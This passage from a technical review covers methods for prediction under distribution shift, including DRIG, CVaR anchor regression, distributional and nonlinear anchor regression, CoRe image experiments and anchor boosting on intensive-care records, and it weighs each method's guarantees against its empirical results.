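In the gene example with added noise, DRIG gives a slope of 1 + 1/(1 + γ), which is 1.17 at γ = 5. This raises the training error from 4.00 to 4.44 but lowers the error from 6.00 to 4.67 if future noise of variance 10 enters X. DRIG can also protect against shifts in more directions with the same number of environments. If a single extra environment shifts two predictors by fixed amounts, the means reveal only one direction, the combination that moved. If the amounts vary from record to record, the second moments usually reveal both directions.

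DRIG's main limitation is that it needs a reference environment with the smallest second moments in every direction. Suppose the environments shift X by 0 and 2, and the one with no shift has extra noise of variance 4 in the outcome. Neither environment then meets the condition. If an analyst applies DRIG anyway, taking whichever risk is smaller as R_0, it gives a slope of 2 at γ = 5. V-REx and group optimization gave the same slope on these data, and it is further from the causal slope than the OLS slope is. *Causality-oriented robustness* relaxes the condition so that several mild environments can serve together as the reference, but the stronger environments must still exceed them in every direction.

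Second moments also take more data to estimate than means. The bound on the error in DRIG's coefficients is proportional to √(p/n_min), where p is the number of predictors and n_min is the number of records in the smallest environment. The bound for anchor regression with a lasso penalty depends on p only through its logarithm.

When the analyst already has data from the target environment, an extension called DRIG-A chooses γ and the weights so that the second moments in the formula match the target's as closely as possible. It can do this even if the target records have no outcomes yet, as when a hospital has admitted patients but must wait two days to learn how they fared.

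### Rare large shifts

An average over environments can hide the one that matters most. Londschien gives an example with two predictors and two hidden variables:

X₁ = shift + H₁ + noise

X₂ = shift + H₂ + noise

Y = H₁ + H₂ + noise

In 90 percent of the data, the environment shifts only X₁, by 1 up or down. In the other 10 percent, it shifts only X₂, by 3 up or down. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for X₁ and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for X₂, so anchor regression treats the two directions alike. To cover the rare shift of 3, whose square is 9, γ must be at least 10. But γ = 10 also protects against shifts of 3 in X₁, three times as large as any X₁ shift in the data, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments.

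Londschien's *CVaR anchor regression* replaces the average squared mean residual with an average over the worst environments only. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. With σ_e² for the residual variance and μ_e for the mean residual in environment e, the method minimizes

Σ w_e σ_e² + γ CVaR_α(μ_e²).

At α = 1 the method is ordinary anchor regression. At α = 0.1 the penalty uses only the tenth of the data from the environments with the largest squared mean residuals, and which environments those are depends on b.

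The objective again exactly equals a worst-case risk. Ordinary anchor regression protects against one ellipsoid of shifts, while the new method protects against many, one for each way of reweighting the training data that gives no record more than 1/α times its original weight. If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, these ellipsoids together contain every weighted average of the training shifts and their opposites, stretched by √γ. With γ = 1, they then cover every shift in the training data. In the example, α = 0.1 is small enough, and the covered set is a rhombus with corners at the four training shifts.

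Londschien sets the variance of the outcome noise at 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones, and all other noise terms have variance 1. The predictors then compare as follows:

| | OLS | Anchor regression (γ = 10) | CVaR anchor regression (γ = 1, α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of X₁ | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Coefficient of X₂ | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Squared error, common environments | 3.22 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
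| Squared error, rare environments | 3.17 | 2.74 | 2.45 |
| Squared error if X₁ shifts by 3 | 4.07 | 3.64 | 4.72 |

CVaR anchor regression is more accurate than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of training environment, because it lowers the coefficient of X₂ without lowering that of X₁. The last row, which uses the average noise level, shows its weakness. The method relies on X₁ more than OLS does, so a large shift in X₁ would harm it most. It therefore suits someone who expects the rare shifts in the data to recur but does not expect the common ones to grow.

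Group optimization here gives an error of about 3.21 in both kinds of environment, almost the same as OLS. The common environments have noisier outcomes, so their total risk is already as high as that of the rare ones, and the method does little to reduce the effect of the large shift.

A small α also makes the estimate depend on fewer environments, which increases its random error. If the training shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the method has no offsetting benefit, because it is equivalent to anchor regression with a larger γ but less precise. In simulations of three non-elliptical or misspecified examples, Londschien found that a smaller α lowered the median error once the sample reached about 1,000 records. In one of these examples, it sometimes raised the error in smaller samples.

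The analyst must also choose how to fit the intercept. Suppose there are no predictors and two environments, one with three quarters of the data, where the outcome is 0, and one with the remaining quarter, where it is 1. If the analyst centres the data first, the intercept is the mean, 0.25. If the analyst includes the intercept in the penalized fit with γ = 1 and α = 0.25, it is 0.5, halfway between the outcomes in the two environments. In ordinary anchor regression, the two procedures agree.

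### Unequal noise and small environments

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assumed that the noise is independent of the anchor, which implies that every hospital's records are equally noisy. Londschien proves that the original theorem still holds if the noise is only uncorrelated with the anchor, which is enough to make the cross terms in the proof vanish. The noise variance may therefore differ between environments.

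However, the theorem then describes a future environment with the average noise of the training data. Suppose the outcome noise has variance 1 in one batch and 5 in another of equal size. The bound assumes a variance of 3, so the error in the noisier batch can exceed the bound by 2 even if that batch's shift is well within the covered set. This is a reasonable guarantee if no predictor can reduce the extra noise, but it does not limit the error in every environment.

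A separate problem arises in small environments, where an analyst can only estimate the mean residual. The average of n residuals varies by chance, so its square exceeds the true squared mean by σ²/n on average. The penalty therefore acts partly on σ², the ordinary residual variance, and a larger γ increases both parts. If every environment has n records, the weight on the true squared means relative to the weight on the variance is

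γn / (n + γ − 1).

As γ grows, this ratio approaches but never exceeds n. With 10 patients per hospital, setting γ to 5 has the effect of a γ of about 3.6, and setting it to 100 has the effect of about 9.2. However many hospitals there are, no value of γ protects against shifts larger than about √10 (3.2) times the typical training shift.

CVaR anchor regression has the same limit, and it is also sensitive to estimation noise. Small or noisy environments often have large estimated mean residuals by chance, so they can fill the worst fraction α even if their true means are close to zero. Noise inflates each squared mean on average. Subtracting an estimate of this excess removes the bias but makes the objective nonconvex, so an optimizer may stop at a suboptimal solution.

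### Censored and ordered outcomes

Many medical outcomes do not suit squared error. Some survival times may be censored, which means they are known only to exceed a certain value, for example because the patient was still alive when the study ended. Other outcomes are ordered grades, such as mild, moderate and severe, with no fixed distance between them.

In *Distributional anchor regression*, Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2022) adapt the method to both kinds. Their models predict the whole distribution of the outcome instead of its average, and they replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gave the actual outcome a low probability. They also replace the ordinary residual, because a prediction cannot be subtracted from an outcome such as "more than five years". Their substitute is the *score residual*. To compute it, they add an extra intercept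 to the model, fix it at zero, and take the slope of a record's log-likelihood with respect to that intercept. The slope shows which way, and how strongly, the record would pull the prediction.

In a standard survival model, the score residual is 1 for a patient who died, or 0 for one who was still alive at last contact, minus the cumulative risk that the model had assigned up to that time. With a cumulative risk of 0.3, the residual is 0.7 after a death and −0.3 otherwise. The method minimizes

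average negative log-likelihood + ξ × average squared part of the score residuals that the anchor predicts.

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this is ordinary anchor regression with γ = 1 + 2ξ.

Kook and colleagues acknowledge that their method's wider scope means giving up some theoretical guarantees. They prove no worst-case theorem for a finite penalty. Their result concerns predictors whose score residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor, which holds in the limit as the penalty grows to infinity. For these predictors, the mean score residual stays constant under any intervention on the anchor, provided that this mean is a linear function of the anchor. In linear anchor regression, by contrast, the whole distribution of residuals stays constant. The method also doesn't recover causal coefficients when the anchor is a valid instrument, and its estimates remained biased in two such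 simulations.

In the simulations with ten ordered grades, a stronger penalty still improved predictions when the test shift was large relative to the variation in training and worsened them when it was not, as expected. Very large shifts push almost every case into the highest or lowest grade, a problem that is specific to bounded outcomes and most severe when there are only two grades.

Kook and colleagues also predicted house prices in the Boston area, leaving out one town at a time and using the towns as anchors. A moderate penalty improved predictions for the three hardest areas, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, but worsened them for most of the others. Part of the difficulty in those three areas could be addressed more simply. The data cap prices at $50,000, and a model that treated prices at the cap as censored predicted these areas better. Adding the penalty to that model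 helped slightly less.

### Nonlinear predictors

The exact theorems for anchor regression, DRIG and CVaR anchor regression all rely on linearity in the same place. If the system and the predictor are linear, a shift twice as large changes the mean residual by twice as much, so modest shifts in training reveal the effect of large ones. A curved relationship breaks this link. Suppose that

X = A + noise

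Y = 0.1X³ + noise,

where A is +1 or −1 and the noise in X is Gaussian with variance 1. The average outcome at a given A is 0.1(A³ + 3A), or 0.4 in one batch and −0.4 in the other. The predictor 0.4X matches both, so its anchor penalty is zero at every γ. If the theorem applied, its error would never grow. But at A = 3 the average outcome is 3.6 and the average prediction 1.2, so the mean residual is 2.4.

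Bühlmann proves a result similar to that of Kook and colleagues for nonlinear anchor regression, which replaces Xb with a flexible function of X. In the limit of large γ, the mean residual is the same for every value of the anchor, provided that the mean residual depends linearly on the anchor and that some function of X makes the residuals uncorrelated with the anchor. The result does not describe the spread of the residuals or give the worst-case risk at a finite γ. If a numerical anchor has a curved effect, the method removes only the linear part of the residuals' dependence on it.

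Bühlmann notes that the linearity condition holds automatically when the anchor is a set of labels, since any pattern of averages across ten hospitals is a linear function of ten indicators. But this covers only the ten hospitals in the data, because an eleventh has no indicator. Similarly, the cubic example meets the condition for its two batches and still fails at A = 3. Extending the result to stronger shifts requires assuming that the pattern continues.

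The other nonlinear versions are justified by analogy with the linear ones. Londschien applies the CVaR objective to decision trees and neural networks but says its robustness guarantee would need a separate analysis. *Causality-oriented robustness* likewise leaves the theory of nonlinear DRIG to future work. Kostin and colleagues prove their results only for linear models but expect them to extend to linear shifts in hidden features that a suitable function could recover from the data. CoRe has a theorem for nonlinear predictors, but it is accurate only for small style shifts.

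In Bühlmann's simulations, whether the anchor penalty helped depended on the type of model. The outcome was partly a linear function of two predictors and partly a step function, and the test data contained much larger shifts than the training data. With random forests, which average many decision trees and cannot extrapolate beyond the values they have seen, adding the penalty with γ = 7 roughly doubled the median absolute error. With a linear model combined with a forest fitted to its residuals, the same penalty cut the median error by 83 percent. Much of that gain reflects how badly the combined model did without the penalty, since the penalized version was only 15 percent better than a plain random forest.

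## Image experiments with shifts built in by the researchers

The CoRe theorems assume that style acts linearly on the image or changes only slightly, and photographs may satisfy neither condition. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen therefore tested the penalty on images they selected or altered so that they knew which feature would change. In most of these experiments, a style feature correlates with the label in the training images. For example, most of the men wear glasses and most of the women don't. The *familiar test set* (test set 1 in the paper) has the same correlation. In the *shifted test set* (test set 2), the correlation reverses or breaks down.

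Each experiment compares two neural networks with the same architecture and training procedure, one with the CoRe penalty and one without (the pooled estimator). The error rates are averages over five training runs on the same data. The work dates from 2017 to 2021, and the networks are tiny by current standards. The one for faces has about 270,000 weights and takes 64-by-48-pixel images. The error rates therefore don't indicate how well current image models would do, but the difference between the two networks still shows how the penalty works.

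### Five experiments with a changed association

Three of the experiments use CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. In one, networks learn to classify faces as male or female from 16,982 photographs in which men usually wear glasses and women usually do not. In the shifted test set, every woman wears glasses and no man does. Each ID group contains photographs of one person, and there are 500 grouped examples. Another version of this experiment replaces the small network with logistic regression on features from Inception V3, a larger network already trained on other photographs.

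In the third face experiment, the task is to detect glasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen saved the training photographs with glasses as lower-quality JPEG files and left the others unchanged. People can barely see the difference, but a network can use it to classify the photographs. In the shifted test set, the photographs without glasses have the lower quality instead. Each group contains different photographs of one person wearing glasses. There are 5,000 grouped examples among the 20,000 images, and photographs without glasses are not grouped.

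The stick figures are computer drawings of adults and children. Height is the core feature and movement is the style feature. In the training drawings, children move a lot and adults stand almost still. The groups are 50 pairs among 20,000 drawings, and each pair shows the same figure in slightly different positions. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say the association is reversed in the shifted test set, but according to their appendix, both adults and children move a lot there, which would remove the association rather than reverse it.

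The last task is to tell horses from elephants. Here colour and animal are naturally associated in the training data, because elephants are grey. The 1,850 training images include greyscale copies of 250 elephant photographs, and each copy forms a group with its original. In the shifted test set, the horses are grey and the elephants are reddish brown.

The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified. The last column, calculated from these error rates, gives the share of shifted images above which CoRe makes fewer errors overall on a mix of familiar and shifted images.

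| Task (style feature) | Familiar, pooled | Familiar, CoRe | Shifted, pooled | Shifted, CoRe | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female (glasses) | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38.5 | 24.1 | 21% |
| The same, pre-trained features | 5.5 | 5.9 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 4% |
| Glasses or none (image quality) | 2 | 13 | 65 | 28 | 23% |
| Adult or child (movement) | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 | 3% |
| Horse or elephant (colour) | 24 | 30 | about 52 | 30 | 21% |

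In every experiment, the penalty raised the error on familiar images and lowered it by more on shifted ones. The increase on familiar images ranged from 0.3 to 11 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, the penalty would reduce overall error only if at least about one in five images came from the shifted distribution. The figures for animals are rough because each test set has only 414 images.

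The loss of accuracy on familiar images was largest in the image-quality experiment. The pooled network had an error of only 2 percent there, but much of its accuracy came from detecting compression rather than recognizing glasses, so it did worse than guessing after the reversal. Removing such an informative cue is bound to increase the error on familiar images.

Even with pre-trained Inception features, logistic regression without the penalty misclassified 30.3 percent of the shifted faces. The penalty raised its error on familiar faces by only 0.3 points, but that error was already 5.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the small network without the penalty. With the penalty, both models had the same error on familiar faces, but the regression misclassified 21.7 percent of the shifted faces, compared with 24.1 percent for the small network.

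CoRe usually reduced the dependence on style without removing it. Its error roughly quadrupled between the familiar and shifted test sets in the experiment with male and female faces, and more than doubled when image quality changed. In a similar experiment, where photographs with glasses were brighter instead of more compressed, CoRe had an error of 6 percent on familiar images and 25 percent on shifted ones, although Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe its performance as hardly affected by the change. Its error rate was the same on both test sets only in the experiment with horses and elephants.

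A small CoRe penalty after training does not guarantee stability either. In one version of the male-or-female experiment, the average within-group variance on the test images rounded to 0.00, yet the error rose from 10.5 percent on familiar faces to 32.9 percent on shifted ones. One reason this can happen is that shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing any classification. The ratio of within-group to between-group variance avoids this problem.

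### Which images belong in a group

The choice of groups strongly affected the results of the image-quality experiment. When a group contains different photographs of the same person, they usually differ in pose, background and lighting as well as compression. The penalty discourages the network from using any of these differences, so only part of its effect concerns image quality.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then paired each of 5,000 photographs with a copy of itself at a different compression level. Only image quality differs within such a pair, so the penalty acts on quality alone. The error on shifted images fell to 13 percent, compared with 28 percent for groups of different photographs and 65 percent for the pooled network. Both images in a pair are compressed versions of a photograph of someone wearing glasses, and their quality differs only slightly. The network became much less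 sensitive to the difference between compressed and unmodified photographs, even though no pair included an unmodified one.

Adding the same copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, because they all showed glasses and had reduced quality, so low quality remained a reliable sign of glasses. The improvement therefore came from the grouping, not the additional images. However, this was not a fair test of ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies to the training data. Compressed copies of the photographs *without* glasses would have weakened the association directly, and an analyst who knows that image quality may change could easily make them. Groups of naturally different photographs are most useful when nobody knows which feature will change, although they protected less well here.

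Grouping photographs of different people with the same label was much less effective. In the brightness experiment, CoRe with this grouping differed only slightly from the pooled network. The two penalties that ignore identity, one on the variance given the label and the other on the total variance, did not reduce the error on shifted faces at any strength. Without a ridge penalty, the one that used labels did reduce the error on familiar images, so it may have acted as ordinary regularization.

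The mix of people in the groups matters too. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the male-or-female experiment with different proportions of men among the 500 grouped examples, and kept the total number of training images the same. Three of the six versions gave these error rates, in percent:

| Men among the grouped examples | Familiar, pooled | Familiar, CoRe | Shifted, pooled | Shifted, CoRe |
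|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38.5 | 24.1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 7.7 | 47.6 | 30.6 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 10.1 | 49.4 | 35.7 |

CoRe's error was higher on both test sets with unbalanced groups than with balanced ones. The pooled network, which ignores the grouping, also did worse on shifted images, possibly because photographs of one person with and without glasses include exceptions to the usual pattern. If all the grouped people are men, the training data may contain few women with glasses, so both networks have less evidence that glasses don't indicate a man. Across the six versions, CoRe's error on shifted images was still 28 to 39 percent lower than the pooled network's, but an analyst who can choose which IDs to collect should cover every class.

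### Experiments without a planted association

The penalty can also help when the training and test images come from the same source, if the training sample is small. In a few hundred photographs, people with glasses may happen to appear outdoors or against darker backgrounds more often than people without them. A network can learn to use these coincidences to detect glasses.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built five small training sets from CelebA, each with 287 to 296 photographs of only ten people. The networks then had to detect glasses in 2,578 photographs of other people. The error rates, in percent, were:

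| Training set | Pooled | CoRe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 21.5 |

CoRe reduced the error in all five cases, by 9 to 29 percent of its original value. The smallest reduction, in the fifth set, is not much larger than the uncertainty from differences between training runs. Both networks classified every training image correctly, so the penalty did not worsen the fit to the training data. Many networks fit these few images perfectly, and the penalty affected which one training produced. The penalty did not sacrifice any accuracy, because the coincidences in the training images did not recur in the test photographs.

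This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the reversals, since nobody altered the photographs or introduced an association. But its groups were unusually informative, with about thirty photographs per person, while most groups in the other experiments had fewer than five members.

A test on handwritten digits examined whether the penalty makes data augmentation more efficient. The training data contained 10,000 upright digits and only 200 rotated copies, turned by 35 to 70 degrees. Ordinary training on all these images gave an error of 22 percent on rotated digits. Grouping each copy with its original and adding the CoRe penalty reduced the error to 10 percent. (A figure caption calls the 22 percent an accuracy, but the text makes clear that it is an error rate.)

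CoRe had lower error on rotated digits than ordinary augmentation for every number of copies that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tried, from 100 to 5,000. With only 1,000 original digits, it also improved accuracy on upright ones. Rotation was not associated with particular digits in this experiment, so ordinary augmentation could have achieved the same result with enough copies. Software can rotate digits easily, so needing fewer copies is only a minor benefit here. It would matter more if each additional example required, say, a second scan of a patient.

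### The choice of shift and penalty strength

The two networks differ only in the penalty, so it almost certainly caused the improvement on shifted images. It is harder to predict how much CoRe would help elsewhere, because Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen chose which feature would change and used groups in which that feature varied, as their theorem for strong shifts requires. An analyst with a real collection of photographs may not know whether its groups vary in the feature that will change later.

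Completely reversing a misleading cue is also an extreme shift. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen motivate their work with research on predicting a person's sex from photographs of the iris. Earlier classifiers had relied heavily on traces of mascara and were less accurate on photographs of people without cosmetics. The cue was missing from those photographs, whereas in the experiment on male and female faces it was present and indicated the wrong answer.

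Error rates for a cue that becomes uninformative, rather than reversing, can be roughly estimated from the published ones. In an equal mixture of the two test sets for image quality, half of the photographs with glasses and half of those without would be compressed, so compression would reveal nothing about glasses. The pooled network would misclassify 33.5 percent of this mixture and CoRe 20.5 percent. For male and female faces, the error rates would be about 20 and 15 percent. CoRe's advantage would be 13 and 5 points, compared with 37 and 14 on the shifted test sets.

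Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested some less extreme changes. In the brightness experiment, they made every test image brighter, whether or not the person wore glasses. The pooled network performed poorly on these images too, while CoRe's performance changed little when its groups contained the same photograph at different brightness levels. In the image-quality experiment, they varied how strongly they compressed the photographs. The pooled network's results differed greatly between average quality settings of 40 and 50. The researchers suggest that at 50, image quality may no longer predict glasses well enough for the network to rely on it, so the penalty would have less to correct.

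The choice of λ is harder to assess. In the experiments with ten people per training set, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen chose λ by its performance on validation photographs from the same source as the test photographs. Their preprint doesn't include a rule for choosing λ in the experiments with a planted association. The same procedure would select little or no penalty there if the validation images had the same association.

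The researchers generally advise increasing the penalty weight λ until the validation loss begins to rise considerably. In the image-quality experiment, however, the error on familiar images rose from 2 to 13 percent, which many users would consider too much. Someone without access to shifted images might have stopped at a weaker penalty and gained less protection. This is less of a concern in the experiment with male and female faces, where a wide range of λ values gave substantial improvements.

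The pooled network is also the only competing method in the main comparisons. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain that methods such as domain-adversarial training, which tries to remove information about an image's source, require environment labels and cannot use IDs. The experiments therefore don't show whether collecting IDs is a better use of effort than recording where each image came from.

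Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen left end-to-end training of large networks with CoRe to future work. Their Inception experiment applies the penalty only to a logistic regression on fixed features, so it cannot show whether the penalty would lead a large network to learn different features. The pair-based method in *Invariance Pair Guidance* uses a different, dual-update training procedure, so its results do not test the CoRe penalty at larger scale.

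## Tests on data with natural shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen knew which feature would change in their image experiments because they had changed it themselves. When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, its patients, equipment and prescribing habits may all differ from those in the training data by amounts that nobody has measured. Tests on such data are more realistic than tests with constructed shifts, but harder to interpret. If a penalty doesn't help, the shift may have been small, or it may have been in a direction in which the anchor never moved the training data. The new outcomes may also be noisier, which no predictor can change.

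### Bicycle rentals and gene activity

Rothenhäusler and colleagues ran two tests on real data in the paper that introduced anchor regression. In the first, they predicted bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. The data contain 17,379 hourly counts from 2011 and 2012. They used the date as the anchor because rentals vary greatly from day to day for reasons the weather does not explain. Each day is an environment with about 24 records, and the penalty acts on predictions that are too high or too low for a whole day.

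They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks of about five months each, trained on four blocks and tested on the fifth. They computed the average squared error for each test day and compared the quantiles of these daily errors. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90 percent quantile, about 10 percent below that of OLS. For the 5 percent quantile, which describes the most predictable days, the best γ was about 0.35. Raising γ therefore reduced the error on bad days and slightly increased it on good ones, as the theory predicts.

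The chi-squared formula for Gaussian data gives 2.71 for the 90 percent quantile and 0.004 for the 5 percent quantile, which was roughly right for the bad days but far off for the good ones. The 10 percent improvement is probably somewhat optimistic, because Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the best γ on the same held-out blocks they used to measure the error. The data also come from a single rental scheme, so the test covers only changes over time.

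In the second test, Rothenhäusler and colleagues checked whether associations between genes in one human tissue recur in others. They used 13 tissues with more than 300 samples each and measurements of 12,948 genes. They picked 200 genes at random, predicted the activity of each from all the others, and ranked the predictors in two ways. One ranking used ordinary lasso coefficients after adjusting for the anchors (γ = 0). The other used the smallest absolute value that a coefficient takes as γ goes from 0 to 1, so a gene ranks highly only if its coefficient stays large throughout. They then counted how many of the top-ranked genes, up to 20, were also at the top in another tissue. The top genes from the second ranking recurred more often.

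Tissue could not serve as the anchor because the data provider had already normalized each gene's activity within each tissue, which removed the differences in averages that the penalty uses. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead used the donor's sex, the genotyping platform, and computed summaries of genetic and other variation. Some of these summaries come partly from the gene-activity data, so they don't strictly qualify as anchors.

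Finding the same genes again is also much easier than predicting well in a new tissue. On average, a lasso explained 37 percent of the variance in held-out samples from the tissue it was trained on. In other tissues its R² was slightly negative, meaning it did worse than predicting the average. Finding the same genes again is therefore useful to someone deciding which genes to study further, but it is not evidence that anchor regression predicts accurately across tissues.

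### Anchor boosting for intensive-care records

Londschien and colleagues ran a much larger test on records of about 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases in Europe, the United States and China. They predicted blood levels of creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, 24 hours ahead, and of lactate, which rises when the circulation fails, 4 hours ahead. They also predicted two events, acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours. Each model had 100 to 200 predictors summarizing the patient's recent measurements and treatments.

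The anchor was the database each record came from. Londschien and colleagues predicted each of six core databases with a model trained on the other five. They expected the remaining three databases to differ most: a Chinese children's hospital, patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. For these, they trained on all six core databases, to imitate an analyst who builds a model for general intensive care and would leave such unusual patients out of the training data.

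A linear model may miss important interactions between clinical measurements, so they also developed a nonlinear version called *anchor boosting*. Ordinary gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining error. Anchor boosting changes what each tree corrects:

1. *Start with a constant.* Predict the average outcome for every patient.
2. *Adjust the residuals.* To each record's residual, add γ − 1 times the mean residual of its database. With γ = 5, a residual of 0.3 in a database with a mean residual of 0.1 becomes 0.7.
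3. *Fit a small tree to the adjusted residuals.* The tree asks up to three questions in a row about the predictors and so sorts the records into at most eight groups, called leaves.
4. *Compute the leaf values.* Choose the values that minimize the anchor objective when added to the current predictions.
5. *Take a small step.* Add one tenth of the tree's values to the predictions, then return to step 2. The standard model has 1,000 trees.

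The fourth step matters most when γ is large. Suppose one leaf contains all the records from one database and no others, and every residual is 0.1. With γ = 50, each adjusted residual is 5. Ordinary boosting would use their average, 5, as the leaf value, although adding 0.1 would remove the error. In practice, each leaf contains records from several databases, so changing one leaf's value alters the mean residuals that the other leaves must correct. But the objective is quadratic, so solving a single system of linear equations gives the best values for all leaves.

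Bühlmann had proposed a form of anchor boosting without this calculation, and Londschien and colleagues also left it out at first. The best step size then depended strongly on γ, and at γ = 50 or more the fit diverged even with very small steps. With the calculation, the step size needs no special tuning, and fitting 1,000 trees to a million records takes less than a minute on a 32-core computer.

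For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace residuals with the score residuals of Kook and colleagues. They also use a probit model, which converts scores into probabilities with the Gaussian distribution, instead of the more common logistic model. With the logistic model, the anchor objective is not convex, which makes calculating the leaf values unstable.

Like the other nonlinear versions, anchor boosting has no worst-case guarantee at finite γ. One advantage of trees is that their predictions stay moderate under a large shift, whereas a linear model's might become extreme.

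### Gains and missing gains

The table gives the reductions in squared error that Londschien and colleagues report for creatinine when γ is larger than 1.

| Database predicted | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China (PICdb) | about 3% | 1–3% |
| 207 US hospitals (eICU) | about 1% | slight |
| Boston, 2001–2008 (MIMIC-III) | about 1% | slight |
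| Switzerland (HiRID) | about 1% | none reported |
| Chicago area (NWICU) | about 1% | none reported |
| Salzburg (SICdb) | none reported | 1–3% |
| Infection patients in Zigong, China | none reported | 1–3% |
| Amsterdam (AUMCdb) | none reported | none reported |
| Boston, 2008–2022 (MIMIC-IV) | none reported | none reported |

The results for the other tasks were similar. For acute kidney injury, a standard measure of how well a model identifies rare events improved by about 1 percent for some databases and about 4 percent for the children's hospital. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty improved results on some databases, often the three that Londschien and colleagues had expected to differ most.

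These figures show what the penalty can achieve at a favourable γ, which an analyst would not know in advance. The penalty helped both types of model on only three of the nine databases, so its benefit depends on the model as well as on the shift. The older Boston database is also an easier test than a new hospital, because the training data included later patients from the same hospital. The reported errors are for databases that were not used in training, so they measure the benefit of the penalty there but not how much accuracy it loses on familiar data.

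In the intensive-care data, error differed between databases by much more than the penalty changed it. The standard deviation of log creatinine is 0.68 in the older Boston database and 0.53 in Salzburg, so always predicting the local average would give a squared error about 65 percent higher in Boston, even without any shift. The original anchor theorem assumes that every environment is equally noisy, in which case the largest shifts would produce the largest errors. Here, a large error may reflect unpredictable patients instead of poor transfer.

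### Converting accuracy into patients

Londschien and colleagues looked for a measure of shift that does not depend on the noise level. For each database, they trained ordinary models on random subsets of its own patients, starting with 25, to find how many patients a local model needs to match the imported one. If a few are enough, the imported data are of little use there, so the database must differ greatly from the training data.

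By this measure, the children's hospital was clearly the most different, since fewer than 100 of its patients were enough to match the imported creatinine models. A good choice of γ roughly doubled the number of local patients needed for the older Boston database with anchor boosting, and for the 207 US hospitals, Salzburg and Zigong with linear anchor regression. For the children's hospital, the penalty increased the number needed by relatively few patients, although it reduced the squared error there more than anywhere else.

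The two measures differ because additional data help less and less. A model trained on 50 patients improves quickly with each new one, so matching a 3 percent reduction in error may take only a few more patients. A model trained on thousands has almost stopped improving, so matching a 1 percent reduction may take thousands more. The conversion is useful because it shows how much more local data would give the same improvement, but the error still falls by only 1 percent.

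Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most where the new data differ most. The squared errors for the children's hospital and the linear results for Salzburg and Zigong support this. But the penalty also helped on the 207 US hospitals and the older Boston database, which are among the databases for which imported data are worth the most. The evidence for a general pattern is fairly weak because it comes from only nine targets and two types of model.

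### Choosing γ in practice

To choose γ without data from the new hospital, Londschien and colleagues left out each training database in turn and picked the value with the smallest average error on the left-out databases. The procedure usually selected a γ between 1 and 4. They consider this range reasonable for the core databases but too low for the three unusual ones.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests why. Average log creatinine is between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six core databases but −0.38 in the children's hospital. If the core databases are weighted equally, the children's hospital is about ten times as far from their overall average as a typical core database is. A tenfold shift corresponds to a γ of about 100. This figure overstates the problem, because the models use each patient's current creatinine as a predictor and so account for much of the difference. Still,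 no one could have predicted a shift of this size from the six core databases alone.

Bühlmann's suggestion to choose γ by minimizing the largest error across the left-out databases would not solve the problem, because the databases with the largest errors may be the noisiest.

Setting γ from outside knowledge raises a different problem, because the best γ also depends on the strength of ordinary regularization. Londschien and colleagues added lasso and ridge penalties with a common weight λ (unrelated to the λ of CoRe) to linear anchor regression. Each time they increased λ tenfold, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten. Over the hundredfold range of λ they tried, the best γ therefore changed by a factor of about 100, although the shift stayed the same. A γ based on the expected size of the shift could be right at one value of λ and badly wrong at another.

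They know of no explanation for this relationship. Both penalties may shrink some of the same unreliable coefficients, so that strengthening one leaves less for the other to shrink. Part of the anchor penalty's benefit would then come from ordinary regularization. For anchor boosting, they found no clear relationship between γ and the number or depth of the trees. The effect of γ looked similar with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trees, which suggests that the penalty acts mainly through the first few hundred.

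### Anchors that violate the assumptions

Londschien and colleagues also compared four anchors in the lactate task:

- the database
- the database combined with the type of admission, the type of insurance, the ward and the year
- the patient's diagnosis codes
- the identity of the individual patient

Diagnosis codes clearly violate the condition that nothing else in the model influences the anchor, because hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, so they reflect what happened to the patient. The linear method could still reduce the error in Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital with each of the four anchors. Anchor boosting gave similar but less consistent results. Even patient identity helped, although object identity was a harmful anchor in the linear illustration of CoRe.

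This is encouraging for analysts who have no ideal anchor. Londschien and colleagues take it as a sign that the method works more widely than its theory implies. It may also mean that the choice of anchor matters less than the theory suggests, because at a moderate γ, many different groupings of patients reduce the model's reliance on the same unreliable relationships. Either way, the worst-case theorem does not apply to an anchor like the diagnosis codes, so the only evidence that such an anchor is safe comes from the databases in the test.

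### What local data are worth

Londschien and colleagues describe the accuracy of models without any local data as rather poor. They therefore examined how the best strategy changes as a hospital collects outcomes for its own patients, and distinguish three regimes:

- With very few local patients, it is best to use the imported model unchanged.
- With more, it is best to adjust the imported model to the local data.
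- With many, it is best to train on local data alone and ignore the rest.

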